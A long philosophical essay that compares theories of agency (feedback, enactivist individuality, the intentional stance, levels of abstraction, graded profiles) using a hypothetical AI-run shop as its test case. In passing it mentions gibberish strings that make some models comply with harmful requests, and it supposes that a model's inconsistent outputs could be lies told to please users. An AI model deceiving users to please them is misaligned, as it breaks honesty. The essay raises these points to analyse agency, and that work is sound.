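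The Assistant is a further candidate in the shopkeeper's case, because Marks and colleagues also allow that one persona may play another. The shopkeeper's prompt gives a new name and job to a model that developers trained to voice the Assistant, so the Assistant may be playing the shopkeeper as Roberta plays the Queen. A customer could test this by asking which of the shop's cleaning products make a poisonous gas when mixed. A thrifty shopkeeper who wants to make a sale has some reason to answer. If the shopkeeper declines just as the model does under any other name, knowing about the Assistant gives better predictions than knowing about the shopkeeper. Keeling and Street's own reasoning would then count against the shopkeeper having a mind, although the Assistant could still have one. This seems the most serious difficulty for a verdict in the shopkeeper's favour.

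### Dispositions to act and quasi-beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also consider interpretationism but reach a more cautious conclusion. On this theory, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them, so we must attribute both together. If the shopkeeper orders 12 items, it may want 40 and believe it has 28, or want 52 and believe it has 40. We can tell which only from a longer and fairly consistent record of its behaviour.

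They don't think it matters much that language models mostly produce text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. As evidence that models adapt their actions, they cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it tended to ask for a smaller share as responder if it had already been the proposer. Coding agents are better evidence, because they break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails.

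Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications: an agent's goals come from its prompt, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training and instructions together produce a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first seems the least troubling for a theory based on prediction, since a new employee's goals may also come from a manager, and knowing them still helps us predict what the employee will do. The shopkeeper's notes in setup C partly solve the memory problem.

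The patchwork makes behaviour unstable, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to a model. A small change in the wording of a question can change what the model does. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that every session creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess with you today has no interest in the poetry you asked for yesterday. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things*, a post on LessWrong, likewise treats each conversation as its own subject for the intentional stance. The second is that all the sessions share a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the inconsistent outputs are lies.

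These replies have different consequences for the shopkeeper. If every session is a separate agent, setup C has a new shopkeeper each morning. But yesterday's notes help predict today's orders, so it is more efficient to describe the shopkeeper as one agent that lasts all week. If the stable goal is pleasing the user, the beliefs and desires belong to whatever has that goal, and the shopkeeper is only one of the ways it behaves. Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) is another interpretationist essay, but it is about the chatbot, whereas Keeling and Street apply the theory to characters. The difference could matter when a customer demands an undeserved refund, because a wish to please her predicts that she will get the money, while a wish for profit predicts that she won't.

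Chalmers avoids some of this by attributing only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system with the corresponding belief, and likewise for quasi-desires. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses a new term because most philosophers don't accept that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape if it carries a map.

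Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute to be useful. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, which looks more like a prediction about the context than a psychological state. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer". The point about villains is fair for the model but weaker for the shopkeeper, whose prompt stays the same while the shop is open.

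Minimal agency does not require real beliefs, so quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires may be enough to meet a stance-based criterion. Chalmers could then agree with Keeling and Street that the shopkeeper is a minimal agent and still disagree with them about whether it has a mind.

### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott and colleagues, whose criticism of the causal test came up under feedback, turned the intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n options, their measure comes to

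score = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂(1/n)]

where π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β U(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes, and U(s, a) is how well that action serves the goal on average. π_β is the prediction we get by imagining an agent that favours better actions, more strongly when β is larger. E is the average over what the system actually does. We choose the β that best fits the system's behaviour, so a system that pursues the goal carelessly can still get a positive score.

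Suppose the stock readings 28, 32, 36 and 40 are equally common and the shopkeeper can order 0, 4, 8 or 12 items. U is 1 if the order would bring stock to exactly 40, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives each order a probability of 0.25.

| How the shop orders | Score |
|---|---|
| The right amount every time | 2 bits |
| The right amount 90 percent of the time, otherwise one of the other three at random | 1.37 bits |
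| 12 items whatever the reading | 0 bits |
| At random | 0 bits |

For the shop that is right 90 percent of the time, the best β is about 3.3, and the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033/0.25) = 1.37. The shop that always orders 12 is perfectly predictable, but the goal doesn't help predict its orders, because 12 is the right amount on only a quarter of days.

The score depends on which goals we allow. If U could refer to the order itself, the shop that always orders 12 would get 2 bits for the goal of ordering 12. A spreadsheet formula that orders 40 minus the reading gets the full 2 bits for the original goal, the same as a perfect shopkeeper.

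Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes a different approach that may deal better with the spreadsheet. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which is more probable given a system's behaviour, that the system is an agent pursuing a goal or that it is a device that just maps inputs to outputs. A one-line formula predicts the spreadsheet perfectly, so the device hypothesis should do well there. A device description of a shopkeeper that also copes with cartons, lost deliveries and angry customers would need a much longer list of rules.

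### Whether the stance is too generous

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too readily. The usual example is a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, a use of the word that seems to strip it of most of its meaning.

A commenter on *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition*, another LessWrong post, replies that we take different stances towards thermostats and people, and that these lead to different predictions. This explains why attributing beliefs and goals to thermostats rarely misleads us. Attributing them to characters can mislead us more easily, because when a shopkeeper writes fluent emails, we are inclined to treat it as we would a person and expect things it may not do. For example, we might expect Claudius to keep its promise to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer.

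A better reply is to attribute goals only when no simpler explanation predicts as well. "It switches on below 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior as well as "it wants 20 degrees" does. Keeling and Street exclude Wilson and the pirate this way. But the verdict then depends on which simpler explanations anyone has thought of. If researchers found a short rule that predicted the shopkeeper's orders and emails, the shopkeeper would stop being an agent on this criterion even though it hadn't changed.

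Rejecting interpretationism would not necessarily change the verdict. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents (systems built around a language model) can have both. Psychofunctionalism is a possible exception, since its defenders may deny beliefs to systems whose inner workings differ so much from ours.

### Whether models have intentions

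*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning on a particular occasion, and that language models don't have such intentions. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The intention can be implicit, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

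They think a model can't have even this much, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. It is also trained only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one. On their view, readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence.

The claim about the numbers is true only at the start. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates a word's representation with information from the words around it, so "bat" after "cricket" soon differs from "bat" after "cave". They also describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent, although nobody had told it there was a board. A system trained only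 to predict symbols can therefore learn to represent what the symbols are about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that such numbers have many possible interpretations, and that nothing in the network determines which one is right.

Suppose the shopkeeper is planning a Halloween display, orders 12 bats and receives 12 cricket bats. We would expect it to complain to the supplier. For an interpretationist, being disposed to complain is a large part of having intended to order Halloween bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require the right sort of internal cause, so they could accept the prediction and still deny the intention.

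They also argue only that models lack the intentions needed to *mean* something, not that models lack agency. A bacterium lacks those intentions too. The shopkeeper's orders could be the acts of a minimal agent even if its emails were, strictly speaking, meaningless.

### "Is 3 + 5 = 8?"

Some outputs are hard to predict from the beliefs and goals of any sensible character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", to which a knowledgeable and honest assistant would simply say yes. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning text, but then answered that the sum was incorrect, switched to saying it was correct, and apologised for the confusion.

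The cause seems to be a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model represents the Assistant both as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. On this account, the model is still trying to portray a character but failing.

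That may be right, but Marks and colleagues worked it out after seeing the answer. Someone who knew only about the bias would have predicted the first word correctly, while someone who reasoned from the Assistant's honesty and knowledge would have got it wrong. They treat several other oddities as limitations or bugs too, including models' claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and the strings of apparent gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests. Each explanation is plausible, but if every failure counts as a bug, no output could count against the theory. The theory would be more convincing if they said in advance which kinds of question will produce such failures.

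A pattern can be real despite a few failures, just as the auditor's description of the year held despite ten odd orders. We still attribute beliefs to people who sometimes say "left" when they mean "right". Whether failures undermine the pattern depends on how often they happen and whether they affect the behaviour in question. A shopkeeper that gets a trick arithmetic question wrong may still order the right number of items every day. If it made the same mistake when subtracting 28 from 40, we could soon no longer predict its orders from the goal of keeping 40 items in stock.

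### How well the stance predicts the shopkeeper

In all three setups, the shopkeeper passes a lenient version of the criterion that requires only useful predictions. Even in setup A, if a user suggests doubling the price of water, we can expect advice that covers both profit and the risk of losing customers.

Setup A is a doubtful case under the stricter version, which also requires that nothing simpler predicts as well. Its conversations may be short, and a general idea of what shopkeepers say would often be enough to predict them. Setup B is a better case because the shopkeeper has to respond to events that its prompt doesn't mention, and one goal helps predict many of those responses. Talk of beliefs is also more appropriate in setup B. Shanahan is wary of taking such talk too seriously for simple chatbots, but thinks it becomes more legitimate as systems gain ways to consult the outside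 world, as the shopkeeper does when it reads the stock count.

In setup C, the stance can even predict mistakes, such as the shopkeeper's failure to reorder when an outdated note still lists a lost delivery as due. A rule based only on the stock reading would predict an order, but someone who attributes to the shopkeeper the false belief that the items are on their way will correctly predict none. A rule that also subtracted the items in the notes would do just as well here, but it would not predict that the shopkeeper is likely to start ordering again once the supplier admits the loss.

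These verdicts assume that the goals belong to the shopkeeper and not to the Assistant playing it. An operator could test this by asking three groups of forecasters to predict the shopkeeper's next hundred decisions. All three would get a long record of the shopkeeper's past behaviour. The second group would also get the shopkeeper's goals, and the third would instead get a description of how the Assistant behaves in other roles. If the goals gave the best forecasts, there would be a good case for calling the shopkeeper the agent. If the description of the Assistant did better, especially on refunds, lies and dangerous requests, the shopkeeper would be in the same position as the Ruthless Queen.

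## The verdicts side by side and why they differ

The five criteria would still disagree about the shopkeeper even if forecasters made their best predictions by using its own goals. The table lists their verdicts on the character. For normativity and the stance-based criterion, it shows the verdict under the strict version, because the shopkeeper passes the lenient version in every setup. The verdicts are based on the assumption that the goals belong to the shopkeeper and not to the Assistant playing it.

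| Criterion | Setup A | Setup B | Setup C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Fails. A user has to supply the stock count. | Passes. Each reading can correct the last order. | Passes. The correction continues the next morning. |
| Individuality | Fails. The prompt would restore it if someone deleted its replies. | Fails, for the same reason. | Fails. The notes and the conversations can each continue alone. |
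| Normativity (strict) | Fails. Bad advice costs it nothing. | Fails. The operator pays for the server whatever the profit. | Fails. It can set itself a standard but doesn't depend on meeting it. |
| Interactional asymmetry | Mostly fails. It changes the shop only through the user. | Partly passes. It sets prices and chooses suppliers. | Partly passes, a little better. Its notes shape the next conversation. |
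| Stance-based (strict) | Doubtful. A general idea of shopkeepers predicts short chats well enough. | Probably passes. Its goal predicts responses to events the prompt doesn't mention. | Probably passes. Its outdated notes even predict its mistakes. |

The readings, tools, notes and timer improve the results on feedback, asymmetry and prediction, but make no difference to individuality or strict normativity. A more capable model would probably follow the same pattern, because it would restock more reliably but the operator would still pay for the server.

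### Changing the bearer

Some verdicts change if we apply the criteria to the model alone or to the whole system, meaning the model, prompt, program, tools, notes and timer together. These are the results for setup C:

| Criterion | Character | Model | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Passes | Fails (changed) | Passes |
| Individuality | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Normativity (strict) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
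| Interactional asymmetry | Partly passes | Fails (changed) | Passes or nearly passes (changed) |
| Stance-based (strict) | Probably passes | Doubtful (changed) | Probably passes |

The model by itself has no target of 40, since the same model may be running another shop with a target of 60 at the same time. The program, not the model, feeds the output back into the input. "It wants 40 items" would also be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in other conversations. The stance verdict is doubtful rather than a clear no, because some preferences seem to show up outside the Assistant's own lines, as in the coin-flip experiment.

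The timer is outside the character, like an alarm clock that someone else has set, but it is part of the whole system, so the system wakes itself as an animal with a body clock does. This comparison holds even though the operator installed the timer, because the animal didn't install its body clock either.

In setup B the model's verdicts change in the same way, but the whole system has no timer and gets the same verdicts as the character. In setup A the whole system also gets the same verdicts as the character, because it just waits for the user. If we counted the user as part of that system, it could meet the feedback criterion and, on Tomczyk's view, the individuality criterion too.

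The whole system might meet the criteria for individuality and strict normativity only in the variant where the shop must earn $10 a day to pay for its server. In that variant, the shop's orders bring in profit, the profit pays for the server, and the server produces the orders. The character would have a weaker claim to meeting the criteria than the business, since anyone with the prompt and another server could bring the character back after a bankruptcy.

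### Four questions about a conflict

When two verdicts on the shopkeeper conflict, it helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Are the criteria applied to the same bearer?
2. Do they set the same threshold?
3. Do the parties dispute a fact?
4. If none of these explains the conflict, do the criteria name different properties?

The easy checks come first. People can settle which thing they are calling an agent by saying so, whereas a dispute about a fact may take an experiment. Checking whether they mean different things by "agent" comes last, because that is hard to establish before ruling out the other explanations.

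Thresholds can differ even when two people use the same list of conditions. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where two speakers used versions of the three enactive conditions. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, found rudimentary forms of all three in systems that learn from rewards, although designers specify the systems' goals. Barandiaran argued that current AI systems lack the self-maintaining organisation of living agents. They were discussing partly different systems, but they also disagreed about how much a goal supplied from outside counts. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) sets an even lower threshold for normativity. It requires only that an agent use stored information in later interactions with its environment, as the shopkeeper in setup C does whenever it reads its notes.

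The main conflicts so far sort as follows:

| Conflict | What explains it |
|---|---|
| Barandiaran and Almendros deny that ChatGPT is an agent, while Keeling and Street think its characters plausibly have minds. | Bearer. If both discussed the character, a difference of property would remain. |
| A thermostat passes the 1943 test and fails the causal one. | Threshold. The causal test also requires adapting when actions have new effects. |
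| The shopkeeper passes lenient normativity and fails the strict version. | Threshold. Only the strict version requires the standard to be its own. |
| More control over its timer could give the shopkeeper a full pass on asymmetry under the 2009 scoring, but not under the 2024 reasoning. | Threshold. The later reasoning also requires norms of its own. |
| Birch thinks no character outlasts a reply, and Keeling and Street disagree. | Mostly threshold. They differ on how much has to carry over. |
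| A forum post finds norms of the model's own in its training objective, and Barandiaran and Almendros do not. | Threshold, because the post counts any norm the system stores. They may also dispute whether the weights store the objective, which is a fact. |
| Critics disagree about whether models notice their own mistakes. | Fact. |
| The shopkeeper's goals may or may not predict its decisions better than the Assistant's would. | Fact. The forecasting test could settle it. |
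| In setup B, the shopkeeper passes on feedback and prediction but fails on individuality and strict normativity. | Property. |

### One conflict taken through all four

If the parties have different properties in mind, this suggests that they are arguing about a word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Its opening example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it at some point. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

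To detect such disputes, Chalmers proposes a method of elimination. The parties stop using the suspect word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, and not just verbally. That sentence must also be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that agreeing on it, either way, would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original question. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably wholly verbal.

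Suppose a cybernetician thinks the shopkeeper in setup B is an agent, and an enactivist denies it. The cybernetician may be thinking of the whole loop and the enactivist of the model, but they still disagree when they agree to discuss only the character.

The enactivist and the cybernetician set different conditions, not different thresholds for the same one. If the enactivist only wanted better error correction than the cybernetician does, a good enough record of restocking would change his mind. But even a perfect record wouldn't help the shopkeeper meet the individuality condition, and a bacterium that swims clumsily still meets it.

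Then they go through the facts and agree on all of them. The reading is 28 and the shopkeeper orders 12. The weights stay the same, and the operator pays for the server. If someone deleted the shopkeeper's replies, the prompt would restore its manner.

So the cybernetician and the enactivist stop using "agent" and related words such as "act" and "autonomous". Barandiaran and Almendros offer a neutral word, "task", for something that is an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does. Both sides agree that the shopkeeper performs the task of restocking and uses the error to do so, and that restocking does nothing to keep the shopkeeper in existence.

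They may still disagree about whether only self-maintaining systems can develop minds. This matters to Barandiaran and Almendros, who hold that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through playing chess. In their view, calling language models agents therefore assumes that the models are on the way to having minds. But the cybernetician never thought that agents need minds, so she could accept all of this and still call the shopkeeper an agent. The disagreement about minds is therefore separate from the original dispute.

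Barandiaran and Almendros also leave open whether a system can complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. An enactivist who thinks it can't would expect the shopkeeper to fail if left alone for months, so the two would disagree about a fact after all. The vending simulation is evidence against that expectation, since the model kept its business profitable for a simulated year.

If the enactivist makes no such prediction, the two parties can use what Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. They can define an agent₁ as a system that uses errors to correct its behaviour, and an agent₂ as a system that meets the three enactive conditions. Both can accept that the shopkeeper is an agent₁ and not an agent₂, so their dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what else the parties believe, so another pair might have a substantive dispute over the same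 sentence.

A verbal dispute can still matter, and Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples. If an insurance policy covered losses caused by "autonomous agents", a court would have to decide what the phrase means before the operator could claim for 72 unwanted items.

His method also has an exception. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who stopped using it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but those disagreements would still be real. The argument over what makes pumping a norm for the heart may be a case like this. Both sides can agree that selection favoured pumping and that pumping keeps the animal alive. If they still disagree about which of these facts explains why the heart *ought* to pump, they may have no simpler words for that disagreement.

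### Conditions that fall together

The enactive definition requires all three of its conditions, and two of them presuppose the third, individuality, so a character that fails on individuality fails all three. The first table gives partial credit for asymmetry only because it judges each condition separately. On a strict reading, all three rows are failures for the same reason.

Counting the five rows as votes would therefore be a mistake. On the strict reading, the shopkeeper in setup B fails three criteria and meets two, but the three failures amount to a single objection. The feedback and prediction criteria are each independent. The shopkeeper could meet the feedback criterion even if its goals did not help predict anything else it did, and a character in setup A can be predictable without any feedback from the shop.

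The structure also limits how confident we can be. The redesigned shopkeeper's name and manner survive only in notes that it has to keep renewing. Suppose we are 30 percent confident that it meets the individuality condition, 50 percent confident that it would then have norms of its own, and 50 percent confident that, given both, it would be the source of its interactions. Our confidence that it meets the whole definition is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Better evidence about its norms and influence could never raise this above 30 percent. None of it should change our confidence that the shopkeeper corrects its stock.

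### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent except relative to a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior choices about how to judge it. They work mostly in reinforcement learning, and they divide the 2009 definition into four conditions. Each needs a choice that, in their view, is arbitrary:

- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program can include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Where we draw it can affect which policy is best.
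- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which variables we put in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged about their own test.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees may have the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour at all. We need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
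- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Since agency requires all four, they conclude that it is frame-dependent too. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

Each of these choices affects the verdict on the shopkeeper. Whether it wakes itself depends on whether the boundary includes the timer. Defining its policy as a function of the whole conversation or of the stock reading determines whether the carton deliveries change that policy. The goals we allow determine whether the shop that always orders 12 items seems to pursue one.

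But their last step doesn't follow. Even if every condition varies with the frame, the combined verdict may not, because a system that fails one condition in every frame fails the whole definition in every frame. The enactive verdict on the shopkeeper seems to be an example, since the shopkeeper still failed on individuality when the bearer was changed to the model or the whole system.

Abel and his co-authors could answer that individuality, as they define it, only requires a boundary, and observers choose boundaries. But the 2009 definition requires the system to make its own boundary, because of the regress argument that *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) restates. Even if that argument doesn't cover every agent, a self-made boundary reduces the number of reasonable frames. It would be odd, for example, to leave out a bacterium's membrane. Observers still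 have some choice with a person, who maintains both a body and a mesh of habits. They have far more with the shopkeeper, because it makes no boundary.

### Levels of abstraction

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders developed a similar idea two decades earlier, but they made the choice depend on a purpose. Their *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defines a level of abstraction as a finite set of observables, which are variables that each have a fixed range of possible values and a statement of what they represent. Observables such as colour and acidity are needed to judge a wine but are irrelevant to ordering it, which requires the maker, vintage and price.

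*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) defines agency relative to a level of abstraction. At a given level, an agent responds to a stimulus by changing state (interactivity), can change state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

The shopkeeper in setup C passes or fails depending on what the observer can see. The supplier sees only emails, orders and deliveries. At this level, the shopkeeper meets all three conditions because it responds to news of a lost delivery, sends orders in the morning without any message from outside, and switches from ordering 12 to ordering 2 after the cartons arrive. The engineer who maintains the software also sees the timer, the full text of each conversation and the weights. At that level, the shopkeeper fails on autonomy because the timer sets off every morning's activity, and on adaptability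 because the function that produces the text never changes.

The supplier and the engineer don't disagree, as long as each says which level they are using. The supplier's level is useful for planning deliveries, and the engineer's for finding out why the shopkeeper stopped ordering. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but it stops being arbitrary once someone says what the verdict is for. They suggest something similar when they propose predictive power as one possible principle for choosing. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents, so the method doesn't favour generous verdicts.

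Frames also overlap with the bearer and threshold questions, because choosing a boundary means choosing a bearer, and deciding which changes count as adaptation sets a threshold. Two people who share a frame and still disagree probably dispute a fact or have different properties in mind.

Some choices of frame serve someone's interests. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal or technical context. They add that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to the model.

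### Two opposite formulas

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argued that with language models we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that language models are better understood the other way round, as collective intelligence without agency. Facal reports that Barandiaran made the same argument in 2026.

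The formulas look like flat contradictions, but each side uses both words in its own way:

| | What Floridi means | What Barandiaran and Almendros mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acting successfully and "learning" to do better. Language models have it. | Maintaining oneself and regulating one's interactions by one's own norms. Language models lack it. |
| Intelligence | Thinking, reasoning and understanding. Language models lack it. | Human knowledge, stored in text, that a system can put to work. Language models have it. |

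Floridi's disagreement with Barandiaran and Almendros is partly about what "agency" means. He contrasts a language model with a sea wave, which affects things but can't learn to affect them differently. This contrast doesn't require a model to maintain itself, so he could accept the enactive verdict about agency in the enactive sense. Barandiaran and Almendros don't deny that models perform tasks successfully.

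Part of the disagreement is about facts, though. Floridi holds that models process the form of a text and not its meaning, while Barandiaran and Almendros credit them with abilities far beyond recombining tokens by their statistics. Some of Floridi's evidence was that a January 2023 version of ChatGPT couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and he noted even then that such errors tend to get fixed. The network that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves is better evidence, and it favours Barandiaran and Almendros on this point.

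Floridi's formula also raises the question of what does the learning. He attributes the learning to reinforcement learning, which ends before the shop opens. The learner in his sense is therefore the model together with its training process, while the shopkeeper learns only through its conversations and notes.

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* rejects "intelligence-free" as a description of these systems but also questions whether they are agents. On its narrower definition, an agent is something that things can be "up to". This is yet another property, and the choice between two suppliers might be up to the shopkeeper even though the shopkeeper fails the enactive conditions.

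### Whether every criterion is a struggle

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, claim that agents built on language models struggle to satisfy whichever criterion of agency one chooses. They argue that every criterion presupposes that we can identify the agent. It must be distinguishable from its surroundings (identifiability), stay the same within a session (continuity) and across sessions (persistence), and not contradict itself (consistency).

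They think language models undermine these conditions in four ways. The models keep no record of earlier exchanges, choose words partly at random, can respond very differently to small changes in wording, and receive everything as text. They think memory and tools help but can't remove the problem, because saved notes are only more text for the model to read, and it may still contradict them.

The feedback criterion is a counterexample. The shopkeeper can word its emails differently every day and still bring stock back to 40. Suppose it forgets to reorder on one morning in ten, at random. Each new reading gives it another opportunity to reorder, so the probability that it forgets three mornings in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Feedback works well against random errors but helps less with errors that repeat, such as trusting the same outdated note every morning.

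The shopkeeper does fail on individuality and strict normativity, but not for Perrier and Bennett's reasons. It fails because it doesn't maintain itself. A perfectly consistent database that never forgets anything fails for the same reason, while a bacterium passes even though it changes direction partly at random. Making the shopkeeper more stable therefore wouldn't change either verdict.

Perrier and Bennett's argument is strongest against the stance-based criterion. If rewording a customer's complaint reversed the shopkeeper's decision about a refund, the shopkeeper's goals would be a poor guide to its behaviour. They say that how often this happens is an empirical matter, and their evidence ends in early 2025. They also propose that if an agent persists, an observer should in theory be able to build a classifier that recognises it across sessions by its behaviour. Roytburg and Ippolito's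 classifiers come close to this test, and their partial success with personas suggests some persistence, although the simulator kept reminding the models which persona to voice.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They reply that a person persists however anyone describes her, and that stable legal practices hold a company together, whereas an agent built on a language model has nothing comparable. This is a fair point about the bearer, though it doesn't show that every criterion fails. Suppose the operator opens a second shop and lets both shopkeepers read and write the same notes. One writes that 12 items are due, and the other reads this and doesn't reorder. With the feedback criterion, we can tell that the correction failed, but not whether one shopkeeper misled itself or two shopkeepers got in each other's way.

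## Agency as a graded profile

Many of the verdicts on the shopkeeper were "partly", "mostly" or "probably", which suggests that agency comes in degrees. But a single scale from no agency to full agency would not show that the shopkeeper does well on feedback and badly on individuality. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly criticizes the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which treat autonomy as one spectrum although it has several dimensions. An agency profile instead gives a system a separate level for each dimension.

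### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), proposed five dimensions, each with a lower and a higher form:

| Dimension | Lower form | Higher form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance | Chooses actions by working out how valuable their outcomes would be |
| Autonomy | Starts its own activity | Also relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge, and gains new goals |
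| Efficacy | Acts on its surroundings while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world without help or supervision |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Carries out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that it can revise and combine with different goals | Also reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

Under Dennett's test, a system has the lower form of goal-directedness if attributing a goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. A bacterium passes because it reliably avoids harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it has no state that it keeps working toward. The higher form excludes habit. To test for the higher form, psychologists train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant, and see whether the animal keeps pressing. The operator could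 similarly tell the shopkeeper that the city has banned plastic bottles. If the shopkeeper drops bottled water from its next order without first losing money on unsold stock, it is responding to the value of the outcome.

A television lacks even the lower form of autonomy, because it stays off until someone turns it on. In Dung's view, ChatGPT also lacks this form because it waits for a prompt, whereas a computer-controlled video game character keeps acting by itself. Cats have the higher form because they pick up new preferences during their lives.

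Efficacy depends on what people have to do for a system to affect the world. An AI system that only supplies information for a person to act on has no efficacy. By the same measure, someone with locked-in syndrome who can move only their eyes lacks efficacy, while scoring high on everything else. A person with paraplegia still has efficacy because they have many other ways of affecting the world.

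Planning counts only if the system has learned which steps are useful, because a hard-wired sequence shows no flexibility. Dung attributes a minimal form of planning to scrub jays and to systems trained by reinforcement learning. He thinks that having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons are together enough for acting intentionally, but leaves open whether both are necessary. Neither requires consciousness on his account.

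Each new setup adds to the shopkeeper's agency without reducing any part of it. By these definitions, it has no autonomy or efficacy in setup A. It gains efficacy in setup B, where it can order goods and set prices while the operator watches. In setup C its notes let it plan across conversations, and the timer may give it a little autonomy.

An agency profile also has to describe a particular entity, such as the model or the character. Dung says the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. That would be the model's goal, while the shopkeeper's goal is to keep 40 items in stock. The two would therefore have different profiles, even though the same network produces every word.

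### Other lists of dimensions

Dung took efficacy and planning from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023). They declined to draw a line between agents and other systems, and listed four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination. Dung doesn't separately list one of these, underspecification, which is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. With a search engine, the user has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the literature review, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. The shopkeeper would score well on underspecification, because it is told to make a profit but chooses the suppliers and prices itself.

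Chan and colleagues left autonomy off their list because they think it mixes several things. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so on this view they are autonomous but lack agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, kept autonomy and efficacy and added goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle). They grade each dimension from 0 to 5. The efficacy level depends on both how much control a system has and the kind of environment it controls, so complete control of a simulation and slight control of a physical environment are both level 3.

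The word "efficacy" can therefore stand for different measurements. Dung assigns no efficacy to language models without tools, because a person has to act on what they write. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at efficacy level 2, because its replies influence what people think and decide. The shopkeeper in setup A would get a zero from Dung and a positive score from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, although nobody disputes what it does.

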